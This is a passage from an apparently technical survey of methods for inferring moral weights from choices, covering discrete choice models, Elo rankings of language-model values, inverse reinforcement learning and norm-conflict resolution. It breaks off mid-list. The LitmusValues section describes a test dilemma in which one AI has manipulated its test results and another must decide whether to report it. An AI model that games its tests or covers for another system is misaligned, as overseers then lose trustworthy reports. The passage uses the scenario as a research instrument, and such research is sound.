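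In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) trained a neural network to predict choices directly from descriptions of the dilemmas, without estimating a list of weights. It did better than the hierarchical model when weights in the population were skewed rather than bell-shaped. But the participants were simulated, and all of them chose by the weighted sum that Kim and colleagues had assumed. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a wrong assumption about how weights vary between people, but it can't show whether people use weights at all.

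Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used real answers, about 15.2 million of them, from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several weighted sums and a neural network, and measured how many choices each predicted:

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Two rules only: a penalty for swerving and one for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
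| A weight for each character only | 71.9% |
| Characters and the two rules | 75.6% |
| The same, with further rules and combinations of rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The result in the last row is close to the best any model could do, since people who saw the same dilemma disagreed. Wherever the network and the weighted sum gave very different predictions, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a principle that the sum had left out, added it and fitted the sum again. After four rounds, the weighted sum was still easy to interpret and predicted as well as the network, which had more than 3,000 parameters.

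### Does adding up weights assume utilitarianism?

Sivill objects that giving principles weights and summing them "is synonymous with the ethical perspective of utilitarianism". If she is right, the method assumes an answer to the question it is meant to investigate, because it will describe even someone who strictly follows rules as maximising a total.

The best reply is that utilitarianism also restricts what goes into the total. A utilitarian counts only welfare, and counts everyone's equally. The sum in Agrawal and colleagues' model includes a penalty for swerving that stays the same whether the car would hit one person or five, which no utilitarian would accept as a basic principle. The size of the penalty is estimated from the data. Adding the two rules raised accuracy from 71.9 to 75.6 per cent, so the method can show that people do not simply count lives. Ross, who was not a utilitarian,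 also weighed duties against one another.

Sivill's own results also suggest this. The drivers had also rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill treated these ratings as evidence of the drivers' rules and used them to adjust the model's starting estimate of each driver's weights, leaving the sum unchanged. The accuracy of the predictions rose to 85.5 per cent, though it varied a good deal between subsets of the data.

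However, adding up weights requires two substantial assumptions. The first is that enough of any consideration can make up for any other, which rules out lexical priority except as a very large weight. The second is that each consideration counts the same whatever else is present. Many people would deny the second. For example, a promise obtained by fraud may have no force at all, but a simple sum gives it the same weight as any other promise.

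Agrawal and colleagues found that both assumptions sometimes failed. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill a human crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The model with characters and two rules predicted that about 70 per cent of people would sacrifice the human, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between human and animal, but only 30 per cent did. The researchers had to add a rule that favours humans over animals, and then an exception for criminals.

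The researchers also compared the choice between saving a child and saving an old person with the same choice after an adult was added to each side. In a simple sum of weights, the two adults cancel out, so adding them shouldn't change the choice. It didn't when the child's side was crossing legally. When that side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save it if the adult was there, perhaps because they excused a child who was alone. In a new experiment to test this, three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant.

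An observer can improve the sum by adding a feature for each combination, such as "an adult is crossing illegally with a child". Each added feature makes the weights harder to interpret, because the weight of a duty then depends on which combinations are present. In the Moral Machine, adding combinations of rules raised overall accuracy only from 76.4 to 76.8 per cent, so a plain sum is a good summary of most answers there, even though it is badly wrong about some kinds of dilemma.

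### Duties that always appear together

Suppose that in every case where the clinician's silence would harm a relative, the relative is also the clinician's own patient. Preventing the harm and serving that patient then always favour speaking, and by the same amount. If their weights are w_1 and w_2 and both features equal x, their contribution to the value of speaking is

w_1 × x + w_2 × x = (w_1 + w_2) × x

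The choices can determine the sum of the weights but not the individual weights. If the sum is 1, the weights could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 2 and −1. More cases of the same kind would not help determine which pair is correct.

A less obvious example comes from the Moral Machine, where Kim and colleagues' features include "human" and "non-human". When both sides have the same number of characters, one more human on a side means one fewer animal there, so these dilemmas reveal only the difference between the two weights. Estimating each weight separately requires dilemmas in which the sides have different numbers of characters.

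Bayesian models can hide the problem. If the starting assumptions are the same for two inseparable features, the model will divide their joint weight equally and produce two reasonable-looking numbers, even though the equal split comes entirely from the assumptions.

Dilemmas written as stories are especially prone to this. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes one in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure goes with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence with self, independence and privacy. Someone who favours disclosure might care about any one of those six values and be indifferent to the rest.

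The remedy is to vary each feature separately. For the clinician, an observer would want cases at each level of harm in which the relative is a patient and others in which the relative is a stranger. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this principle to build a set of choices for language models, most of them technical rather than moral. Each option has four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. The researchers drew the levels at random and kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so that every choice involved a trade-off. They showed each pair with the attributes in two different orders and the options in both orders. The statistical model's intercept then measures any general preference for the option labelled A, and that preference does not distort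 the weights.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. When Freedman and Toni asked the language models which attribute had mattered most, their answers matched the attribute with the greatest estimated influence only 61 per cent of the time. In a control version, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the drug's packaging, and it had the greatest estimated influence in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the method does not find priorities where there are none.

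### Ranking many rules from pairwise conflicts

Varying amounts becomes impractical with a dozen or more rules. A simpler approach records only which rule gives way when two of them conflict. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, then gives each rule a score s, such that

ln [P(i prevails over j) / P(j prevails over i)] = s_i − s_j

Suppose three of the clinician's rules are to prevent harm, keep confidences and tell the truth. Preventing harm prevails over confidentiality in 73 of 100 conflicts. When confidentiality conflicts with truthfulness, for instance because a relative asks directly whether a test found anything, confidentiality also prevails in 73 of 100 cases. Both results have log-odds of about 1, so preventing harm scores 2, confidentiality 1 and truthfulness 0. The model therefore predicts that preventing harm will prevail over truthfulness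 with log-odds of 2, or in 88 of 100 conflicts. The table compares that record with two others in which the last figure is different.

| Conflict | Record A | Fitted to A | Record B | Fitted to B | Record C | Fitted to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevails over confidentiality | 73 | 73 | 73 | 61 | 73 | 50 |
| Confidentiality prevails over truthfulness | 73 | 73 | 73 | 61 | 73 | 50 |
| Harm prevails over truthfulness | 88 | 88 | 60 | 72 | 27 | 50 |

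Records A and B produce the same ranking, but every prediction for B is off by about 12 points. The choices in Record C form a cycle, and the model gives all three rules equal scores, as it would for a clinician who tossed a coin. A ranking therefore needs a check of how well the scores fit the choices.

The scores also carry less information than the clinician's slope and intercept. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as 12, 11 and 10. The observer therefore cannot say that preventing harm counts twice as much as confidentiality. A duty's score also depends on how serious the breaches of it typically are in the set of cases. If the cases involve serious breaches of confidence and trivial lies, confidentiality will rank above truthfulness even for someone who would rank truthfulness higher when the breaches are equally serious.

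Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same idea but update after every contest. The winner takes points from the loser, more if the result was unexpected. On the usual scale, a gap of about 174 points corresponds to log-odds of 1. Researchers have recently used such ratings mainly to rank the values of language models.

### LitmusValues

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's priorities could give early warning of dangerous behavior. They drew up 16 classes of value, including privacy, truthfulness and care, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their method, LitmusValues, ranks these values using a set of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas.

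Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the dilemmas by expanding short questions into detailed situations with two possible actions, and listed the values that support each action. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Human raters checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the listed values supported the actions, with an average of 4.25 out of 5. When a model picks an action, the values supporting that action count as winning against the values supporting the other, and Elo ratings turn these wins into a ranking.

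Chiu and colleagues ranked the values of more than 20 models. Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models of the time, and creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, much like the clinician's, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds what looks like a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

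The ratings have the same weakness as Emma's dilemma, because several values can support one action. A value that often appears alongside privacy will gain wins from choices that were made to protect privacy. Chiu and colleagues also found that priorities depend on who is affected. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems.

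### Stated and chosen priorities

Chiu and colleagues also questioned two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, directly, asking for example which of two values is more important to uphold. The rankings based on these answers bore little relation to those based on the models' choices. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the answers and first in the choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

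This gap partly depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models, and in some versions let them answer that two values were equal or that it depends. When the direct questions allowed these answers, models gave them at least 48 per cent of the time. The researchers then ranked the values using only the definite answers. For one model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the ranking and the model's choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When forced to answer abstract questions, models seem often to have stated preferences they hardly had.

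When Mahajan and colleagues allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models declined to choose in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The improvement to 0.7 is therefore in the correlation between definite opinions and forced choices, and an agent that is free to decline or ask for help may behave differently from both.

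Mahajan and colleagues also cite *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called ConflictScope. In that study, models moved from "protective" values towards "personal" ones when they no longer had to pick between two options. Giving models a ranking of values to follow improved their agreement with it by about 23 per cent for a set of three values, but by only about 4 per cent for a set of six. Mahajan and colleagues, who used 16 values, found that showing models their own stated ranking often made their choices match it less well.

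Newer models show a similar gap. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with a psychological questionnaire and with 1,440 questions about conflicts between opposed values, such as security and self-direction. Benevolence and tradition came out higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity came out lower for nine. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model's support for the value rose above the neutral level when Zhang and colleagues told it to argue for that side of a conflict, and fell when they assigned it the other side. Because the ranking changes so readily with the assigned role, it describes the model in a particular role, and the neutral version is only one of the roles the model might have.

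The number of options can also affect the results. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared choices between two options with choices among four. In dilemmas where the chooser had to act, both people and models moved away from truthfulness, care and justice and towards wisdom, cooperation and adaptability when given four options. Their weights may not have changed, because the extra options may have offered compromises that the original pair did not. But a ranking from two-option dilemmas is a poor guide to what someone will do when a compromise is available.

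### Wording, order and averaging

A ranking of values assumes that the values have an order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each of someone violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. They presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of comparisons for each model and 60 in all. They could read the probability the model assigned to each answer before it produced a word, so they did not need to ask the same question many times.

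In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer to every pair. The model gave all of those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 8 of these sets. Wasson and colleagues considered whether a model might switch between several internally consistent rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order. People's moral judgements also shift with order, and Wasson and colleagues did not try to determine whether models are more sensitive to it than people are. They had to run the models without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that deliberate before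 they answer.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers across severity and order, four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging.

An average over both orders is still useful, although their criticism is right about what it can predict. Suppose a model slightly favours one answer, with log-odds of 1, and strongly favours whichever option comes first, with log-odds of 3. It gives the favoured answer 98 per cent of the time when that answer is first and 12 per cent of the time when it is second. The average is 55 per cent, which correctly identifies the answer the model favours apart from position. But position decides most of the individual answers, and the ranking alone would not show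 this. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards a half, and probabilities close enough to a half always fit some mixture of rankings. A good fit after averaging is therefore weak evidence of an underlying order.

Small changes in wording cause similar problems. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that a model may give steady answers when the layout or phrasing of a question changes, while its moral stance still depends on whether the wording is positive or negative. Language models used as judges add another error, because they tend to record a hedged answer or a refusal as a vote for one side. Mahajan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both relied on such judges.

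A more practical check is whether a ranking predicts behavior outside the dilemmas that produced it. Chiu and colleagues report that the values they measured help predict risky behavior in HarmBench, a separate safety test. The Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranked models' values using a much larger set of 43,960 questions and 3,302 values. The rankings only sometimes predicted what models did in new situations unrelated to safety.

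## Estimating weights from sequences of actions

Discrete choice estimation treats each dilemma as separate, but many duty conflicts unfold over time, and an act may be worth choosing mainly because of what it makes possible later. Suppose the relative will suffer 5 units of harm if nobody ever warns them, but only 1 unit if the warning comes a week late. The clinician can speak today, or wait a week and try to persuade the patient to tell the relative, which works 60 per cent of the time. If the patient refuses, the clinician can speak then.

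An observer who took today's silence as final would conclude that confidentiality weighs at least 5 times as much as a unit of harm. But waiting costs only one unit of harm, plus a 40 per cent chance of having to break the confidence after all. For a clinician who would speak if persuasion failed, the two acts have these values:

V(speak today) = −w_C

V(wait) = −w_H − 0.4 × w_C

Waiting is better whenever 0.6 × w_C is greater than w_H, so the silence shows only that w_C/w_H is at least about 1.7. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this kind of inference by searching for the reward function that would explain an observed sequence of acts, given where each act leads.

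### Markov decision processes

IRL describes the decision-maker's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the states the decision-maker can be in, such as "the patient has refused once"
- the actions available in each state
- the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, such as the 60 per cent chance that persuasion works
- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state
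- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Any past event that creates a duty must therefore be recorded in the state. If the observer's list of states leaves out a promise made last month, the model will not show that a later act breaks it.

To get moral weights from a reward function, researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as promises broken and people hurt. A path is a sequence of states and actions, and its feature counts are the totals for each feature along the path. If the clinician waits, fails to persuade the patient and then speaks, the path's counts are one broken confidence and one unit of harm. Without discounting, a path's reward is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

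### Maximum-entropy IRL

The model's paths should have the same average feature counts as the person's. If someone's journeys average 0.7 broken promises, the model's paths should too. But this requirement is too weak by itself. If every weight is zero, all policies are equally good, including the one the person followed. Many distributions over paths can also have the same average counts.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the counts. This makes the model as uncertain as possible about everything except the counts. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the derivation. The observer maximises

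−(sum of P(path) × ln P(path) over all paths)

on two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and the average of each feature equals its observed average. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition and sets the derivative for each path's probability to zero. The logarithm of each probability then equals a constant plus the path's feature counts times their multipliers, so

P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

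where f(path) is the list of feature counts, w is the list of multipliers, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. The multipliers are the reward weights. The result is the noisy choice rule applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

A computer finds the weights by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that makes the observed paths more probable. For one path, the gradient is simply

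observed count − expected count

If the person breaks more promises than the model predicts, the fitting procedure raises the reward for a broken promise, which makes the penalty smaller. The procedure stops when the predicted and observed counts match.

### Two routes

Take two routes to the same place. Route A breaks one promise and hurts nobody. Route B keeps the promise and hurts one person. Let c_P be the cost of a broken promise and c_I the cost of an injury, where each cost is a moral weight multiplied by β. If the person takes A 70 per cent of the time, then

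c_I − c_P = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

An injury therefore costs about 0.85 more than a broken promise. But these choices don't show how many times more it costs, because very different pairs of costs have the same difference:

| Cost of a broken promise | Cost of an injury | Ratio | Model takes route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 6.7 | 70% |
| 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.9 | 70% |
| 10.00 | 10.85 | 1.1 | 70% |

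A computer will still return a single pair of numbers. Suppose the fitting starts with both costs at zero, so the model takes each route half the time. The person averages 0.7 broken promises and 0.3 injuries per journey, while the model averages 0.5 of each. The fitting therefore keeps lowering the cost of a broken promise and raising the cost of an injury by equal amounts, until they reach about −0.42 and 0.42. Read literally, the negative cost would mean that the person likes breaking promises, but it comes entirely from starting at zero.

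To fix the ratio, the observer needs a comparison that does not exchange promises for injuries one for one. Suppose route D breaks two promises and hurts nobody, and that the person takes B 46 per cent of the time when only B and D are open. Then

2 × c_P − c_I = ln(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ −0.16

Adding this to the first equation gives c_P ≈ 0.69, so c_I ≈ 1.53 and the ratio is about 2.2. A choice between two broken promises and two injuries would not have helped, because it only doubles the difference the observer already knows.

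A route that breaks no promise and hurts nobody would also let the observer determine the ratio, since the log-odds of taking it rather than A equal c_P. But if the harmless route had no drawbacks, this estimate would depend entirely on how often the person broke a promise for no reason. If the harmless route were longer, the observer would also have to estimate how much weight the person gives the extra time.

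The result also depends on which routes the observer counts as separate. Suppose A is two streets, each of which breaks one promise and hurts nobody. The model now gives each street a probability of 35 per cent, and the estimated difference falls from 0.85 to ln(0.35 / 0.3), or about 0.15. The estimate changes even though the person's behavior has not, because the model now predicts that people would choose the two streets together more often than B even if all the costs were equal.

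### The same formula in economics

Economists developed a nearly identical method under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields reached the same formula for choices. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, U(s) the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there, including everything that may follow:

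Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected U of the next state)

U(s) = (1/β) × ln(sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions)

The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). The only difference from the rule for separate dilemmas is that Q includes future rewards.

Ignoring a later chance to act can greatly distort the estimated weights. The clinician in this example has weights of 0.75 for confidentiality and 0.25 for harm, with β = 4 and no discounting. Facing a harm of 5 with no later chance to speak, the clinician stays silent 12 per cent of the time. With the option of a week's persuasion, the clinician stays silent today about 72 per cent of the time. An observer who knew β but ignored that option would infer a ratio of confidentiality to harm weights of about 6.8 instead of 3.

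The two fields explain the randomness differently. Economists assume people always choose the best act, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. In much of machine learning, the decision-maker instead gets an extra reward for the entropy of the policy. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why people should care about entropy. If the clinician speaks in 28 per cent of apparently identical cases, the economists' version gives a reason to look for facts missing from the record. But both versions give the same probabilities, so the choices alone can't show which is right.

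Researchers have applied IRL to very large numbers of real people, though not to duty conflicts. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting model improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Why even a known policy leaves the reward undetermined

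In the example with two routes, an extra route was enough to determine the ratio because a broken promise had the same weight wherever it occurred. If the reward can be any function of state and action, more observations of the same kind do not identify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who knows the entire policy still cannot recover the reward.

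Counting the unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n unknowns free, one for each state. Rearranging the economists' formulas gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) × ln P(a in s) + U(s) − γ × (expected U of the next state)

Cao and colleagues show that the observer can replace U with any numbers, and the resulting reward will produce exactly the observed policy.

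Suppose the clinician can promise secrecy before a consultation and is then bound by the promise until the case ends. Take any reward function that explains the clinician's policy with γ = 0.9, add 2 to the reward for everything the clinician might do while bound, and subtract 1.8 from the reward for making the promise. The extra 2 comes one step after the promise, so it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when the clinician decides whether to promise, and the two changes cancel. The choice between speaking and silence is also unchanged, since both acts gain 2. The clinician behaves the same way under either reward function, even though promising is worse and being bound is better in the altered one.

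The two reward functions lead to different predictions if the circumstances change. Suppose a new law cancels half of all such promises at once, and under the original rewards the clinician would then promise half the time. Under the altered rewards, promising still loses 1.8 but is half as likely to gain the 2, so its value is 0.9 lower than under the original rewards. With β = 1, the clinician would promise 29 per cent of the time.

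Observing the clinician before and after the law would therefore help decide between them. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward function, except for a constant added to every action in every state, if the same reward function applies in both and their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. The constant affects no choice. If no reward function fits both policies, the person's weights have changed or the model is wrong.

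It is hard in practice to find two environments that differ enough. The observer has to solve a set of linear equations, and if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Most researchers have only one environment and rely on assumptions instead. They may assume a formula with few parameters, such as a weighted sum of features, or they may fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for example by setting the reward for silence to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is false, the model can fit the policy perfectly and still predict the wrong behavior in new circumstances. They point out that using ln P(a in s) as the reward will fit any policy exactly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the inferred weights are correct. However, some predictions about changed circumstances are the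 same for all the rewards that fit, so the problem does not affect them.

### Combining demonstrators who disagree

An observer who can ask questions need not wait for informative routes to come up. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) first learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. They then show a judge pairs of paths, ask which is better, and use the answers to estimate a weight for each reward function. Before the first question, they treat all non-negative weights up to a fixed size as equally likely. They choose each question from a sample of possible ones, picking the one that would rule out the most remaining weights in the worst case.

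When the weights sum to one, the combined policy minimizes the weighted average of its relative entropies from the experts' behavior. For example, if one expert takes route A 90 per cent of the time and another takes it 20 per cent of the time, equal weights give a policy that takes it 60 per cent of the time, because the policy averages the experts' log-odds rather than their percentages.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds, with computer programs as both the experts and the judge. In the first, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six lost people and fight a fire. The method was given the reward for fighting the fire, and learned the norm of helping people from 50 simulated demonstrations. The judge chose the path that saved more people, and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and scored 40 for fighting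 the fire. Another method, which learned a single reward function from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but scored only 12 for the fire. The comparison was uneven because that method had neither the demonstrations nor the reward for fighting the fire.

The judge in this test followed a lexical priority, but a large enough weight on saving people could produce the same choices, because there were at most six people and 75 steps.

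In the second world, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and had to avoid breaking vases. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The judge wanted deliveries, help and cleaning in a particular ratio, which the researchers varied. They measured the relative entropy between the ratio the agent achieved and the one the judge wanted. It was close to zero for most ratios. When they replaced 10 per cent of the answers with random ones, the error rose sharply. But even with 30 per cent random answers, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

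The researchers also tried a judge who preferred paths with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both experts avoided vases and the method allows no negative weights. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious judges. But it is a limitation for an observer who wants to know the judge's own weights, because the method cannot represent a judge who rejects something all the experts agree on.

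Each weight also applies to a whole expert rather than a single duty, so a high weight on the first expert could reflect concern for people, for vases or for both. The tests measured how closely the agent's behavior matched the judge's wishes, not whether the method had found the correct weight for each duty.

### What a value means and how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the meaning of a value from its weight. Their method learns the meaning from pairs of paths, each labeled with how much better one path serves the value than the other. A neural network turns these comparisons into a reward function for that value. The method learns the weights by using maximum-entropy IRL to find the weighted sum of these reward functions that best reproduces an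 agent's behavior.

The comparisons must be numerical because a ranking does not determine the scale of each value's reward. If the learned reward for a value were twice as large as it should be, the value's inferred weight would be half what it should be. The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how they weight it. If two clinicians disagreed about what counts as a breach of confidence, the method would treat this as a difference in how much they care about confidentiality.

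The researchers tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In one environment, firefighters in a burning building balanced professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. The learned meanings ranked random pairs of paths correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. The inferred weights were almost exact, such as 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6. However, the method fitted the weights to the agents' true policies, not to a limited sample of their actions, so this test included no sampling error.

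The other environment was a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, where drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the meanings almost perfectly, and its policies reproduced the drivers' routes apart from ties. But some of the weights were wrong:

| Driver's true weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
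| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 |

The first driver gives sustainability no weight, but the method estimates a weight of 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to use less fuel, so different weightings of sustainability and efficiency lead to the same routes. Another probable reason is that the simulated drivers always took the best route, so their choices only set bounds on the weights. The firefighters chose with some randomness, so their choices also showed how close the options were in value.

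### Shared prohibitions and personal weights

Some duties may work as constraints that everyone in a group respects, while other duties have weights that differ from person to person. Shah and colleagues designed their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), to find both from a mixed set of paths with no record of who took which. The observer chooses the number of types of people in advance. The method then repeats three steps:

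1. It estimates the probability that each path came from each type.
2. It updates each type's weights by maximum-entropy IRL, giving more influence to the paths that probably belong to that type.
3. It looks at the states that nobody visited, and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed paths sufficiently more probable.

In the third step, forbidding a state removes every path through it, so the remaining paths become more probable. If, under the model, a third of paths would cross a tile but no observed path does, forbidding the tile raises the average log-likelihood by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the weights already reduce that share to 1 per cent, the gain is only about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the method would forbid the tile in the first case and treat it as merely disliked in the second. The threshold therefore partly determines whether a duty appears as a constraint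 or as a large weight.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on 20 simulated paths through a small grid, half from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method recovered both agents' main preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary tiles that neither agent had any reason to visit. An observer of clinicians could make the same mistake by inferring a rule against an act that the clinicians never needed to perform.

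On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in identifying the forbidden tiles was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. In a separate comparison over 50 runs, the average error was 0.023 with two types of agent and 0.027 with one. This difference was much smaller than the variation between runs, so allowing for two types was not the main reason for MOCI's lower error. Separating the types matters more for estimating the weights, since a single set of weights would average the two agents' opposite tastes.

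MOCI can only find absolute prohibitions, so it can't represent a rule that people usually follow but sometimes break, such as a speed limit. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) proposed MESC-IRL, a maximum-entropy method that can learn both hard and soft constraints. A soft constraint is a penalty that the decision-maker will accept if the reason is good enough, so the size of the penalty is a moral weight in the sense used here. All these methods have to discover from behavior what people are avoiding. If the observer already knows the rules and can write them in logic, only their weights need to be estimated.

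## Estimating weights on explicit rules by relative entropy

Some duties are written rules, as in a professional code. An observer may know all the rules but not which one takes priority when two conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, take the rules as given and estimate only their weights. They look for the weights that would make a rule-following agent behave most like the person observed, and they measure the difference in behavior by relative entropy.

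### Writing duties in temporal logic

Many duties concern the order of events. A clinician may have to stay silent until the patient consents, or to warn a relative sooner or later. Kasenberg and Scheutz write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next time step |
| G p | p is true now and always |
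| F p | p is true now or eventually |
| p U q | q is eventually true, and p is true until then |

A duty never to disclose is G(not disclose), and a duty to warn is F(warn). A duty to stay silent until the patient consents is roughly (not disclose) U consent. But U also requires the patient to consent eventually, so a clinician who stays silent when the patient never consents violates the formula. The observer has to add "or G(not disclose)" to allow this case.

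A Markov decision process can represent this rule only if the state records whether the patient has consented. LTL provides this record because software can convert each formula into a small machine with a few internal states, such as "waiting for consent", "consent given" and "rule broken". The observer then combines the state of the world with the state of every machine, and the best act depends only on this combined state.

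### The cost of breaking a rule

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz work out what an agent with known weights should do when it can't satisfy all its rules. The agent may ignore a rule at any time step, but it pays for doing so. The violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that the agent must ignore for the rule to hold over the remaining steps. Suppose the rule is that the relative must always be informed, and the relative is uninformed for the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.9, the violation cost is

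1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

The agent multiplies each rule's violation cost by the rule's weight, adds up the results, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected total.

Their example is a simulated cleaning robot with four rules. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to humans 40,000. The discount factor is 0.99. When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry in three steps, waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming costs 200, so it waits. Broken glass could injure a human, who enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it and accepts the damage.

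An observer has to infer the weights from the behavior. The robot would have waited for the puddle to dry at any damage weight above about 3, so an observer could not tell from the waiting alone that the weight is 200.

### From behavior to weights

Inverse norm conflict resolution estimates the weights in five steps:

1. The observer runs each recorded sequence of acts through the machines for the rules, so that every act belongs to a combined state.
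2. The observer builds the "observed policy". In each combined state, every act that the person performed at least once gets the same probability, and all other acts get zero.
3. For a trial set of weights, the observer computes the expected violation cost of each act and makes the probability of the act proportional to exp(−β × cost). This is a noisy version of the best rule-following policy.
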